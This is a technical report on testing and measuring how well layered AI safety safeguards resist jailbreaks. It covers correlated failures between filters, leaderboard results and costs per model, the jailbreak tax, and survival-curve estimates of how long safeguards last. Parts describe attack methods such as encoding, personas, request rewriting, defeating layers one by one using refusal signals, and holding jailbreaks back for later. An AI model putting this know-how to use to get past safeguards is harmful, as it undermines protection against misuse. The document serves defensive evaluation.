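The argument from this result to jailbreaks is weak. The checker can't verify a certain statement about the length of programs, but a filter doesn't need to verify that statement to block the prompt. A filter that blocked every request would be finite and would let nothing harmful through, so a useful impossibility result has to require that the filter also allow harmless requests. The proof never uses that requirement. The search program also has to go through the prohibited prompts, which assumes there is some way to recognise them.

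Vassilev gives a second theorem for real models, which accept prompts only up to a fixed length. The number of possible prompts is then finite, and for a large enough n the statement is false for all of them. He counts this case as satisfying the theorem because no checker can verify a false statement, but the case doesn't show that any prompt escapes the filter. A finite list could in principle contain every prohibited prompt, though it would be far too long for anyone to write or check.

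His practical conclusion is still probably right, but the better evidence for it is that red teams have repeatedly broken filters that had passed earlier tests. Even if the proof were sound, it would apply only to systems that contain the harmful information, so it wouldn't be an argument against leaving dangerous knowledge out of a model's training. The proof also doesn't show attackers how to find the prompt that gets through, or estimate how long the search would take.

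In NIST's announcement of the proof, Vassilev says the aim of defense is to make new attacks cost more than attackers can afford. He recommends red teaming constantly, updating whenever someone finds a new attack, and preparing to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds.

Anthropic's results give a rough idea of how long it currently takes to break a filter. Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the probe-based design and found one serious break, which took its discoverer 30 hours. The total is a better estimate of the time a typical tester would need, while 30 hours is a better estimate for a skilled or lucky one.

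## Testing the layers together

A developer who has tested each safeguard separately can estimate their combined strength by multiplying the shares of attacks that get past each one. This assumes that the layers fail independently, meaning that an attack that gets past one layer is no more likely than any other to get past the next. For example, if safety training stops 60% of attacks, an input filter stops 70% and an output filter stops 50%, the estimate is that 6% of attacks get past all three (0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.06).

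Multiplying the layers' miss rates gives far too low an estimate if the layers tend to miss the same attacks. Two independent filters that each miss 10% of attacks together miss 1%. But suppose both miss the same 8% of attacks, perhaps because neither can process a certain language, and otherwise fail independently. Together they then miss slightly more than 8%. Adding the second filter reduces missed attacks by about a fifth instead of nine-tenths.

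Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact formula for two layers that check the same input:

both miss = p₁p₂ + ρ × √[p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two layers' miss rates, and ρ is the correlation between their failures, which is 0 if the failures are independent. In the example, a shared blind spot of 8% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.78. Even a correlation of 0.2 would nearly triple the joint miss rate, from 1% to 2.8%.

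### Why layers fail together

Two filters trained on the same jailbreaks will probably miss many of the same new ones. Filters built on the same base model can also inherit its weaknesses.

A layer can miss an attack because it checks only part of the conversation. For example, an input filter that checks only the latest message can miss a request spread over several. Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers missed some harm that was clear only from the request and answer together.

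A service's responses can also help an attacker defeat the layers one by one. Suppose each of three independent layers lets through one in 100 of an attacker's attempts. An attacker who learns only whether the whole attempt succeeded needs about a million tries on average (100³). If the refusals reveal which layer responded, and the attacker can find a way past each layer separately and combine the solutions, the attacker needs only about 300. The operator can make this harder by returning the same refusal, after a similar delay, whichever layer blocked the request.

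In *STACK* (2025), McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues report that an attack designed for layered safeguards succeeded 71% of the time in a setting where conventional attacks never succeeded. They warn developers that tests with existing attacks can overestimate the security of a layered system, because few of those attacks were designed for layered systems.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, examined whether seven alignment methods, which aim to prevent AI systems from causing harm through their own behaviour, could fail for the same reasons. They compared the methods against seven conditions that could make them fail, such as a sudden jump in AI ability or a system that only pretends to share its developers' aims. Training on human feedback, training on AI feedback and training a strong model under a weaker supervisor share five of the seven weaknesses.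 All three add to the standard way of building a model, which makes them easy to adopt but likely to fail together.

Dung and Mai show how much it matters whether safety methods fail independently, using ten hypothetical methods that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten methods fail together once in 10 billion cases. If the methods always fail together, all ten fail once in ten cases, and nine of them add nothing. They base their comparison of real methods on argument, not experiments, and call it exploratory. They conclude that researchers should often favour a method that fails for different reasons over a more reliable one that shares its weaknesses with existing methods.

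### Measured overlap

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured how much safeguards overlap for AI agents, which can take actions such as deleting a database. The safeguards were tested on 560 actions that they should have blocked. One safeguard was a list of 174 rules that check an action's text for patterns. The others were language models that judged the actions.

| Pair | Missed by each alone | Missed by both if independent | Actually missed by both |
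|---|---|---|---|
| Two language-model judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Rule list and one judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

Yang expresses the result as the number of independent layers that would give the same protection:

equivalent layers = ln(joint miss rate) ÷ ln(typical miss rate of one layer)

The typical rate is the geometric mean of the layers' own rates. The two judges in the table are equivalent to about 1.3 independent layers, while the rule list and the judge are equivalent to about 2. Judges from different companies also overlapped, so buying a second filter from another supplier doesn't guarantee independence. Some of the overlap, which Yang estimates at 32% to 62% depending on the method, arises because certain actions are hard for any judge to assess.

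A layer's accuracy on its own was a poor guide to what it added to the other layers. Extra rules for cloud services reduced the rule list's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but the judges would have stopped every additional action these rules caught. A crude list of 50 patterns missed 86% of the actions but caught a few that combinations of three judges had let through.

These figures come from a test in which nobody tried to evade the safeguards. Even without such attempts, the rule list missed 53% of the actions in one outside collection. An attacker who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them, so a rule list and a judge may be nearly independent against ordinary harmful actions but protect much less against someone targeting both.

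### What happens when the layers run together

Alotaibi and Ahmed used attacks that did adapt to the safeguards. They placed seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small open-weight model, and ran an automated attack with 100 harmful requests, first against each safeguard separately and then against all seven together. One filter stopped almost everything, so they also tested the other six without it.

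The best of the six layers let 65% of attacks succeed when used alone. In separate tests, only 47% of the requests had beaten all six, so a developer might have expected 47% to succeed against the combination. The actual rate was 57%, which improved on the best single layer by 8 percentage points, less than half of the expected 18.

Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap to interactions between safeguards, but randomness in the attack probably explains part of it. The attack succeeded on about 74% of requests when the model had no safeguards, and the correlation between repeated runs was 0.62. From those figures, their formula predicts that 67% of requests would succeed in both of two runs. Counting only requests that succeed in several separate tests therefore lowers the estimate even when the safeguards have no effect. Whatever the cause, results from separate attacks don't give a reliable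 estimate for the whole system.

The combined system also refused more harmless requests than estimated. In separate tests of the seven safeguards, 60 of 100 harmless requests were refused at least once. The combined system refused 83, including 23 that had been answered in every separate test. Two of the safeguards alter the prompt or the model's instructions, so they can change how the model and the other layers respond.

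The strongest filter also looked much weaker against a different attack. The first automated attack had a 3% success rate against it, but one in which a language model rewrote the requests had a 19% success rate with about one-thirtieth as many tries. A developer who had tested only the first attack would have trusted the filter too much.

A high block rate can be misleading too. In a repeat of the experiment on Llama 2, a probe blocked 514 of 800 attack prompts but barely changed which attacks succeeded, because the model would have refused nearly all the blocked prompts anyway. Testers should therefore send the same prompts to the model without the added safeguards to see how many harmful answers each layer prevents.

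The models in this study are small and old, and the false refusal rates are far higher than a commercial service would accept, so the exact percentages probably don't apply to current products. The reasons for testing an assembled system still apply.

### FAR.AI's leaderboard

In July 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI tested combined attacks on the main models of four companies. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes 67 techniques, most adapted from research papers, public code and online forums. Twenty-three are ways of framing a harmful request, and 21 add something to it, such as a persona for the model. Seventeen change its form, for example by encoding the text or turning it into an image, and six are fixed follow-up messages. The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways.

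The researchers tested 1,500 of these. A program selected 1,000 at random, and one experienced red teamer designed the other 500 by choosing techniques that tend to work well together. The harmful requests covered five areas: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cybersecurity. Half were for specific technical information with little harmless use, and in the rest the harmful purpose was more explicit.

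Timm and colleagues counted a combination as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75% of the 72 requests in any one area. To save money, they first tried each combination on eight requests per area and dropped it from any area where fewer than four succeeded. They tried the remaining combinations on 24 more requests, again requiring at least half to succeed, before using the full set. A combination that works 75% of the time would fail the eight-request screen less than 3% of the time, so the screening should have missed few universal jailbreaks.

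| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than about $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than about $14,000, if one exists |

The expert's combinations were about 12 times as likely as random ones to become universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5, and about 26 times as likely on Gemini 3.1 Pro. But both methods found the same areas weakest, so a developer can use a low-effort random search to decide which areas to repair first.

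The counts of successful attacks are probably too low. Automated graders judged the answers, and the team compared their decisions with human labels on 600 examples. The graders missed 23.6% of the successful attacks and wrongly counted 2.3% of the failed ones as successes. These errors are unlikely to change the order of the models, because the differences between the weaker and stronger pairs are large.

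### What the dollar figures mean

The $58 and $278 figures are the total cost of the random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. An attacker needs only one, and several successes may be variations of the same idea. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimated the cost, adjusted for near-duplicates, for an attacker who screens combinations cheaply and stops at the first reliable one. The estimates were $102 to $206 per area for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

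Those ranges exclude biology, where the random search found no universal jailbreak for either model. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), claims that $58 was enough to draw harmful information from Grok 4.5 in every area tested. If the attack had to be universal in each area, the full report doesn't support this claim for biology, where even the expert's combinations never reached 75%.

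All the estimates are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software. They also depend on what the model's provider charges per request, so raising the price would make a model look more secure even if its safeguards stayed the same. The number of successful combinations is better for comparing safeguards. The $14,000 figure is a statistical lower limit based on finding no successes. The next section explains how to interpret it.

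### Why FAR.AI calls it a minimum standard

FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards requires that no known or easily discovered jailbreak can reliably make a model give practical help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. A model that fails is vulnerable to low-effort attacks that other companies already stop with publicly described defences, so its developer can't reasonably claim that better protection is impossible or still experimental.

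Passing the test proves much less, and the announcement describes the leaderboard as "a floor, not a clean bill of health". The test leaves out AI agents, harms outside the five areas, and attacks that adapt to the model's responses, which are often the most effective against strong safeguards. Fable 5 passed even though Hall had already reported at least 11 jailbreaks that worked on it.

Timm and colleagues credit the strongest results to more than a year of work on layered defences. They advise developers to check inputs, outputs, the model's written reasoning and its internal activations. Filters should recognise common encodings, read text inside images and consider the whole conversation, which would remove some of the blind spots that layers share. Developers should also train models to prioritise the developer's instructions over the user's, and use every jailbreak they discover as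 a template for future tests.

The leaderboard tests each service from outside, so it can't show which layer stopped an attack. Two services could have the same score even if one has several effective layers and the other depends entirely on a single filter. Only the developer, or a tester with access to the separate layers, can find this out.

### The capability lost in a jailbreak

A jailbreak can make a model's answers worse, a loss researchers call the jailbreak tax. If an attacker disguises a request in a complicated code, for example, the model may make mistakes decoding it or have less capacity left for the task. A developer might see this loss as one more layer of protection, because an attacker who gets through would receive poor advice.

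In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Anthropic, May 2026), Zhu, Wang and colleagues tested this idea with 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models. They used five sets of multiple-choice science questions, mostly about biology, in place of harmful requests. For each jailbreak, they tried ten ways of asking the questions and kept the best score, as a determined attacker would.

Haiku 4.5, the least capable model, lost an average of 33.1% of its normal score. Opus 4.6, at its longest reasoning setting, lost 7.7%. These are relative losses, so a 33.1% loss would take a model from 60% correct to about 40%, and a 7.7% loss would take one from 80% to about 74%.

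Nineteen of the jailbreaks used codes, and much of the difference seems to come from Opus 4.5 being able to read some that Haiku 4.5 couldn't. Wei and colleagues had already found that GPT-4's greater ability made it more vulnerable to encoded requests. Zhu and colleagues' results suggest that greater ability also makes the answers to such requests more useful.

The loss also depended on the type of task. Averaged over all the models, it was 21.8% on the questions that needed the most reasoning and 12.0% on those that mainly tested recall. In a preliminary experiment where a version of Opus 4.6 worked as an agent, a selection of the jailbreaks reduced performance by an average of 40%. Jailbreaks may therefore still seriously impair a model's work on long, complicated projects.

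Even so, Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to assume in a safety case that jailbreaks will meaningfully reduce a model's capability. The average includes clumsy jailbreaks that a skilled attacker would avoid. The strongest automated attack reduced Opus 4.6's score by just 2%. On the three models that Anthropic protects with its Constitutional Classifiers, the same attack got between 92% and 100% of 25 harmful biology requests past the filter.

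The percentage loss is also a poor measure of how dangerous the remaining ability is. On every set of questions, Opus 4.6 scored higher with a jailbreak than Sonnet 4.5 did without one. If a new model is much more capable than the last, its answers after a jailbreak may be more useful to an attacker than the old model's best answers. The developer should have experts measure the quality of the answers its red team obtains, and repeat this for every new model.

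### A test plan

The developer needs a varied set of attacks, including combinations, and a set of harmless requests. It also needs a version of the model without safety training, because the trained model's refusals would hide attacks that the filters had missed. This version must be kept under strict access controls.

1. **Each layer alone.** Send every attack to the model with no safeguards, then with one layer at a time. This shows how many harmful answers each layer prevents.
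2. **Pairs.** Compare the share of attacks that beat both layers with the product of their separate miss rates. A much higher share means that the two have a common weakness.
3. **The whole system.** Run the same attacks and harmless requests through everything that users will face, in the same order. Then let a red team adapt its attacks to the complete system.
4. **The whole system with one layer disabled.** Repeat the test without each layer in turn, to find out how much the others depend on it.

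With four layers, the plan requires 16 setups, including the model with no safeguards. Disabling one of three layers leaves a pair that the developer has already tested. Filters that only approve or block can all score the same requests and answers in a single run, and the developer can then calculate the results for every combination of them with little extra computation. Any layer that changes the prompt or the model's behaviour needs separate runs.

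The pair tests don't have to be large. If two filters each miss 10% of attacks, a set of 500 should produce about five joint misses when the filters are independent and about 40 when they share the 8% blind spot. But the attacks must differ in kind, because 500 rewordings of ten jailbreaks would reveal little about other weaknesses.

For an invented system, the final step might give these results:

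| Setup | Attacks that succeed | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| All four layers | 2% | 1.5% |
| Without safety training | 5% | 1.1% |
| Without the input filter | 2% | 0.6% |
| Without the output filter | 3% | 1.3% |
| Without the probe | 14% | 1.4% |

If this system's probe stops running and the service fails open, attacks become seven times as likely to succeed. The red team should also attack the system with the probe off, because a real attacker could find it in that state during a fault.

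The input filter causes more than half of the false refusals and stops nothing that the other layers miss. It may still be the only defence against an attack outside the test set. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiment, one simple filter blocked every prompt from one kind of attack and none from another. The developer should try several other kinds of attack before removing the input filter.

Evaluators need to set the scoring rules before the test begins. Some of Yang's safeguards could refer an action to a person instead of blocking it, and five of the study's conclusions reversed depending on whether a referral counted as a success. A referral should count as protection only if someone will review the request before the model answers or acts.

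Unnoticed switches between models can affect these tests too. Yang asked for Claude Opus 5 as one of the judges, but Opus 4.8 answered 50 of the 112 batches. In 36 of those batches, the only sign of the switch was the field that recorded the model's name.

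## Measuring how long safeguards last

A test of the complete system measures how well its safeguards work on the day of the test. To estimate how long they will last, a developer also has to measure how much effort or time an attacker needs to get past them, and how that changes while the model is in service.

The developer first has to define what counts as a break. According to the AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*, Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and the US government restricted it on 12 June because of a cybersecurity jailbreak. If any bypass counts, the safeguards lasted three days at most. But Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, describe the jailbreak as narrow, so the safeguards had not yet broken if only universal jailbreaks count.

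Developers can choose among five measures:

| Measure | Formula | Data needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate at a fixed budget | Requests answered within the budget ÷ requests tried | Attacks, a judge and a limit on attempts | Quick and slow breaks count the same |
| Effort to the first universal jailbreak | Hours or money spent until one works | Timed attacks by people or software | Depends on the attacker's skill and tools |
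| Computing to 50% success | Least computing that gets half the requests answered | Logs of every attempt, and the model's size | No value if success stays below 50% |
| Area under accuracy over time | [1/(N − 1)] × Σ [f(k) + f(k + 1)]/2 | Repeated tests with recent attacks | Hides sudden drops |
| Survival curve | S(t) = Π (1 − d/n), explained below | Release and break dates for many safeguards | Misses breaks that nobody reports |

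### Attempts and computing

A success rate at a fixed budget is the easiest measure to obtain, but it doesn't show how hard the attacker had to work. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of one model that complies on the first attempt and another that complies only on the tenth. With ten attempts allowed, the attack success rate is 100% for both.

They propose counting the calculations that an attack requires, including those by the target model, any model that writes the attacks and the judge. For a language model, this is roughly

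calculations ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens

A model with 7 billion parameters needs about 3.5 trillion calculations (3.5 TFLOPs) to process 250 tokens. For each number of attempts, Ehghaghi and colleagues plot the share of requests answered against the average computation used per request. They then find the amount of computation at which that share first reaches 50%.

They tested ten small open-weight models with three kinds of attack, allowing up to ten attempts on each of 200 harmful requests. The first kind used fixed disguises, the second had a language model rewrite the request after each refusal, and the third used the target's parameters to search for effective text. The table gives the TFLOPs needed to reach 50% success for four of the models.

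| Model | Fixed disguises | Rewriting | Search using parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 8.2 | 15.5 | 20.0 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 22.8 | 38.9 | 399.7 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 21.2 | 31.3 | Never reached |
| Qwen3, 4 billion, with extra safety training | 24.5 | 44.8 | 189.0 |

Breaking the larger Qwen2.5 model by search took 20 times as much computing as breaking the smaller one. The larger model has 14 times as many parameters, so each attempt takes about 14 times as much computing. Most of the increase therefore comes from the model's size rather than a need for more attempts. The larger model did resist attacks better, but this improvement was much smaller, with attack success within ten attempts falling from 99% to 73%.

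Extra safety training made attacks that used disguises or rewriting take more effort, but it made search take less. Search succeeded on 36% of requests within ten attempts against the ordinary Qwen3 model and never reached 50%, but it succeeded on 67% against the safety-trained version. Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude overall that such training increases the effort attackers need, but in this comparison that holds for only two of the three attacks.

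The 50% mark can also exaggerate small differences. In another of their models, rewriting reached a 42% success rate and so has no value on this measure, while disguises reached 50% and scored 52.4 TFLOPs. A developer should publish the whole curve, or at least the final success rate beside the computing figure.

The absolute numbers need checking before anyone uses them as limits. The paper's formula and text lengths imply that one call to the judge takes roughly 30 TFLOPs, more than several of the published totals. All these models took little compute to break. The search attack took three to ten hours on one graphics card for all 200 requests, or about one to three minutes per request.

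The amount of computing an attack uses is a useful measure for a developer testing automated attacks on its own model. Outside testers usually can't calculate it, because companies rarely publish the size of their leading models. The measure also leaves out human skill, and an attacker on a hosted service pays the provider's price per request, whatever the computing costs.

### Expert hours

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) gives more detail on Davies's comparison of two models released six months apart. An expert looked for a universal jailbreak that would get answers about biological misuse, which took 10 minutes for the earlier model and more than seven hours for the later one. The institute describes this as a roughly 40-fold increase in effort. The expert used a public attack on the earlier model, which worked on 98% of the requests, and developed a new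 one for the later model, which worked on 89%.

The later model was probably harder to break, but one break time per model is too little data to tell by how much. If break times follow a constant hazard rate, the 95% confidence interval for the true ratio runs from about 1.1 to 1,600. The two times also measure different work, since applying a known attack is much quicker than inventing one. If the first developer had blocked that one public attack before the test, its model might have lasted hours too.

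The comparison covers only biological misuse, which is among the best-defended areas. The AI Security Institute also warns that a model's compliance doesn't show whether its answers are accurate or whether a novice could use them. Its other comparisons show how much break times depend on what the expert attacks:

| Comparison | Shorter time | Longer time |
|---|---|---|
| Recent models from two providers, biological misuse | 30 minutes | 5 hours |
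| One model, other misuse and biological misuse | 10 minutes | 5 hours |
| An open-weight model and a well-defended closed one | 20 minutes | 5 hours |

The institute attributes the gap between providers mainly to how much each company invests in building and testing defences, and to which models it gives the strongest protection. A company may also have filters for only one kind of harm. A single time-to-break figure for a company, or even for a model, would therefore mean little. Davies himself calls attack time "a pretty rough metric".

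Measuring in money usefully combines people's time and computing in one number, but that number depends on prices and the attacker's tools, as FAR.AI's estimates do. It also varies with the kind of harm. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* puts the cost of finding a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in cybersecurity alone at $24.

### Accuracy over time

The area under accuracy over time, introduced earlier for malware detectors, suits filters that a developer tests every month, but it can make a serious decline look small. The jailbreak detector that Piet and colleagues left unchanged went from missing 0.2% of jailbreaks to missing 5.5%. If the decline was steady, its average accuracy was still about 97%, even though it ended up missing 27 times as many jailbreaks as at the start. A developer should plot the share of attacks missed instead of the share caught, and report the worst month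 beside the average.

### Survival curves

A survival curve shows what share of a group of safeguards is still unbroken after a given time. Suppose a researcher watches ten safeguards for 180 days from release. Six break, on days 3, 8, 15, 24, 50 and 80. The other four are still unbroken at the end, so statisticians call their records censored, meaning the researcher knows only that these safeguards lasted at least 180 days.

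The six broken safeguards lasted an average of 30 days, but that average excludes the four that were not broken. Leaving those four out of an estimate of how long safeguards last would be a serious mistake.

One way to include the survivors is to assume a constant hazard rate. The researcher adds up all the days on which a safeguard was unbroken and under observation. The six that broke contribute 180 days in total (3 + 8 + 15 + 24 + 50 + 80), and the four survivors contribute 720. The hazard rate and half-life are then

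hazard rate = 6 breaks ÷ 900 days ≈ 0.0067 per day

half-life = ln 2 ÷ 0.0067 ≈ 104 days

The Kaplan–Meier method doesn't assume any particular pattern. On each day when something breaks, the researcher multiplies the surviving share by 1 − d/n, where d is the number of breaks that day and n is the number of safeguards that were unbroken just before. The share falls to 90% on day 3, then to 80%, 70% and 60%, and reaches 50% on day 50. The median survival time is therefore 50 days, less than half the other estimate. (The curve stays at exactly 50% until day 80, so some software would report the midpoint, 65.)

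If the developer had withdrawn one unbroken safeguard on day 20, the researcher would count it until that day and leave it out afterwards. The break on day 24 would be one break among six remaining safeguards instead of seven.

The two estimates differ because the breaks came early. Four happened in the first 30 days, at a rate almost six times as high as in the remaining 150. A constant rate can't reproduce that pattern, so its curve starts too high and ends too low:

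| Day | Unbroken under a constant hazard rate | Unbroken in the data |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 82% | 60% |
| 50 | 72% | 50% |
| 80 | 59% | 40% |
| 180 | 30% | 40% |

The Kaplan–Meier median summarizes these ten safeguards better than the constant-rate model's 104-day half-life, and is a better basis for deciding how soon to inspect a new one. The half-life implies about two breaks in the first month, but there were four. The constant-rate model is useful mainly for rough planning beyond day 180, when the data end. It predicts that 90% of safeguards will have broken by day 345, but the data can't confirm this.

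Neither estimate is precise. With ten safeguards, a confidence interval of about 98% for the median runs from 8 days to more than 180. A 95% interval for the constant-rate half-life runs from about 48 to 283 days, but it is valid only if the rate is constant. The uncertainty is greater if the safeguards share parts. When one jailbreak breaks three models that use the same filter, the researcher learns little more than from one break.

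The hazard rate can also fall without any safeguard getting stronger with age. If some are weak and some are strong from the start, the weak ones break early and the strong ones remain. In the example, the four survivors each lasted from day 80 to day 180 without a break, for a total of 400 days of observation. This is still compatible with a hazard rate of up to 0.0075 per day, slightly above the average for the whole group, so the lack of breaks doesn't show that the survivors are safer.

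Calendar days can be a misleading measure if few people attack a model, or if its developer takes it offline for part of the period. A developer can instead plot the same survival curve against red-team hours, with one record per tester. A tester who gives up after 40 hours without success is censored at 40 hours. This combines the expert-time measure with the survival curve and uses the data from unsuccessful attempts.

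### What zero successes can show

FAR.AI's test of combined attacks found no universal jailbreak among 1,000 random combinations for either GPT-5.6 Sol or Fable 5. The highest success rate reasonably compatible with such a result is the value of p at which 1,000 failures in a row would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.003

With 95% confidence, at most about 0.3% of combinations work, by the same 3/n rule that applies to a clean sample of filter decisions. The Wilson method, which Timm and colleagues use for their intervals, gives a limit of 0.4%.

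This limit applies only to the set from which the software drew its combinations. That set contains more than 100 million combinations, so even a 0.3% success rate would leave over 300,000 that work. The limit doesn't cover the 500 combinations an expert chose, because they weren't a random sample.

FAR.AI's graders missed 23.6% of successful answers in a comparison with human labels. The threshold for a universal jailbreak was a recorded success rate of 75%. If the graders missed the same share of successes for every combination, one would have to succeed on about 98% of requests to reach that threshold, and the test could have overlooked a combination that worked 90% of the time.

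An upper limit on the success rate gives a lower limit on the average cost of finding a combination that works. If each combination costs $10 to try and at most 0.3% work, finding one costs at least $3,300 on average. FAR.AI's figure of about $14,000 for the two strongest models is a statistical limit of this kind. It applies to a random search with these tools, and an attacker who searches more efficiently could spend much less.

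The same arithmetic shows how much work it takes to prove directly that a safeguard meets a durability requirement. Suppose the requirement is that 19 out of 20 attackers need more than 25 days to break the safeguard. To show this with 95% confidence, the developer needs 59 testers who all fail for 25 days, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. At six hours a day per tester, that is 8,850 hours of work.

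### Two results for the same model

By contrast, OpenAI reports in its system card for the GPT-5.6 models that the UK institute found universal cybersecurity jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 Sol in each of several rounds of testing, often within hours. Some worked on long tasks in which the model acts as an agent to find software flaws and develop attacks. They also seemed to leave the model's abilities intact.

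This finding rests on OpenAI's account, because the AI Security Institute's list of posts, as of 25 November 2026, included an evaluation of GPT-5.5 but nothing on GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards. OpenAI has little reason to exaggerate the finding, but its account omits exact times and the number of failed attempts.

| | FAR.AI | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | Fixed combinations | Developed with live feedback from the safeguards |
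| Access | From outside | Exact policy wording, filter decisions and the monitor's reasoning |
| Harm | Five areas | Cybersecurity |
| Universal jailbreaks | None in 1,500 combinations | Found in every round |

The results are compatible because FAR.AI left out attacks that adapt to the target, while the institute's experts could see why each attempt had failed. FAR.AI may also have tested a repaired system, since its results are from the week of 13 July and OpenAI says that by launch it had worked to reproduce and fix the specific jailbreaks the institute had reported.

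Timm and colleagues also found no universal jailbreak for the previous model, GPT-5.5, but The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the institute had developed one in six hours. The institute couldn't verify OpenAI's final fix. The six hours and the "hours" for GPT-5.6 Sol may reflect different levels of access, so they shouldn't be treated as a trend.

A durability estimate should give more weight to the institute's result than to FAR.AI's, because a determined attacker adapts. The institute's result probably understates how long an outsider would need, since real attackers can't read the monitor's reasoning. Neither test timed novices. A developer whose safeguards must hold against novices has to time novices who have only a customer's access, and let them use whatever experts have published.

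A jailbreak's success rate can fall to 0% after a repair without showing that the safeguards would stop other jailbreaks. OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU-hours on an automated search for universal jailbreaks. With blocking turned off, the model solved 83.0% of a set of cybersecurity tasks under the best jailbreak, almost the same as its normal 83.6%. With the safeguards on, the jailbreak succeeded 10% of the time. Further repairs reduced this to 0%, but OpenAI knew which attack it had to stop. The institute expects more testing to find similar jailbreaks.

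### Keeping a series comparable

A developer that publishes how long it took to break each new model's safeguards needs to know whether the attackers have improved. In February 2026, for example, the institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A team with such a tool may need fewer hours even against stronger safeguards, so a record of human hours should also include how much computing power the team used.

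As with automated attackers, the remedy is to have part of each new team attack an old model. Suppose last year's team needed five hours to break the old model, and this year's team needs six to break the new one. The new model seems 20% harder to break. But if this year's testers need only two hours to break the old model, the new one is about three times as hard. The testers must not know the old model's published weaknesses, and different people should attack each model so that nobody reuses a discovery.

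Fixed tests don't have this problem, but they can't track changes in protection while the count of successful jailbreaks stays at zero. Timm and colleagues ran the same combinations on two versions of Grok. The expert's universal jailbreaks for biology fell from ten on Grok 4.3 to none on Grok 4.5, while results in the other four areas stayed the same or got worse. The count was zero for both the old and new versions of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, so the test couldn't show whether their protection had improved or declined.

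Changing the judge can also make attack success appear to rise or fall. MLCommons, an industry group that develops AI benchmarks, uses the same evaluators to measure the share of safe answers with and without an attack, and reports the difference as a "resilience gap". Developers can do the same over time by keeping old answers and rescoring them with the new judge. If the attack success rate rose from 4% to 6%, but the new judge finds a 5.5% rate in the old answers, the change of judge accounts for most of the increase.

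A model with a smaller gap can still give more unsafe answers. Suppose one model's safe answers fall from 99% to 90% under attack, a gap of nine points, and another's fall from 92% to 88%, a gap of four. The second model gives more unsafe answers both with and without the attack.

### Breaks that nobody reports

A survival curve based on public reports shows the time to the first known break. Barton-Cooper and Gleave explain why many breaks stay unknown. Among the leading developers, only OpenAI and Anthropic offer concrete ways to report jailbreaks, and their bounty programmes for jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons require confidentiality agreements. Anthropic's programme forbids participants from disclosing even fixed jailbreaks without consent. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability reporting programmes. In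 October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent a universal jailbreak to xAI (now SpaceXAI) and received only an automated reply.

A few hidden breaks can greatly change the estimates. In the example of ten safeguards, suppose that two of the four apparent survivors had broken on days 10 and 40. There would be eight breaks in 590 days of combined observation. The constant-rate half-life would fall from 104 days to 51, and the Kaplan–Meier median from 50 days to 24.

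Reporting rules also distort comparisons between companies. After the dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic opened a channel where researchers can report that model's cybersecurity jailbreaks without signing a confidentiality agreement, then publish after coordinating the timing. Fable 5 could therefore have more known breaks than a weaker model whose developer discourages reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent body to publish how often each model breaks, how severe the breaks are and how long repairs take. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models, so he isn't neutral, but these figures would supply the data that survival curves lack.

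### Jailbreaks saved for later

Some attackers may keep a working jailbreak secret and unused until a more capable model appears. *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* makes this argument with a simple model. A jailbreak's chance of still working halves every h months. The value of using it grows by the same amount each time AI capability doubles, which takes τ months. The expected value of waiting Δ months, compared with 1 for immediate use, is

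expected value = 2^(−Δ/h) × (1 + Δ/τ)

This is highest when the attacker waits

Δ* = h/ln 2 − τ

or doesn't wait at all if the result is negative. The post takes τ to be 4.3 months, based on the growing length of software tasks that AI systems can complete. The formula then gives these results:

| Half-life of the jailbreak | Best wait | Chance it still works | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Almost none | Nearly 100% | 1.0 |
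| 6 months | 4.4 months | 60% | 1.2 |
| 12 months | 13 months | 47% | 1.9 |

An attacker gains by waiting only if jailbreaks last longer than about three months, and if they last six months, the gain is only 20%. An attacker who needs money soon, or dislikes risk, would use the jailbreak at once. Half-life here means how long a jailbreak keeps working, which may differ greatly from how long a safeguard takes to break.

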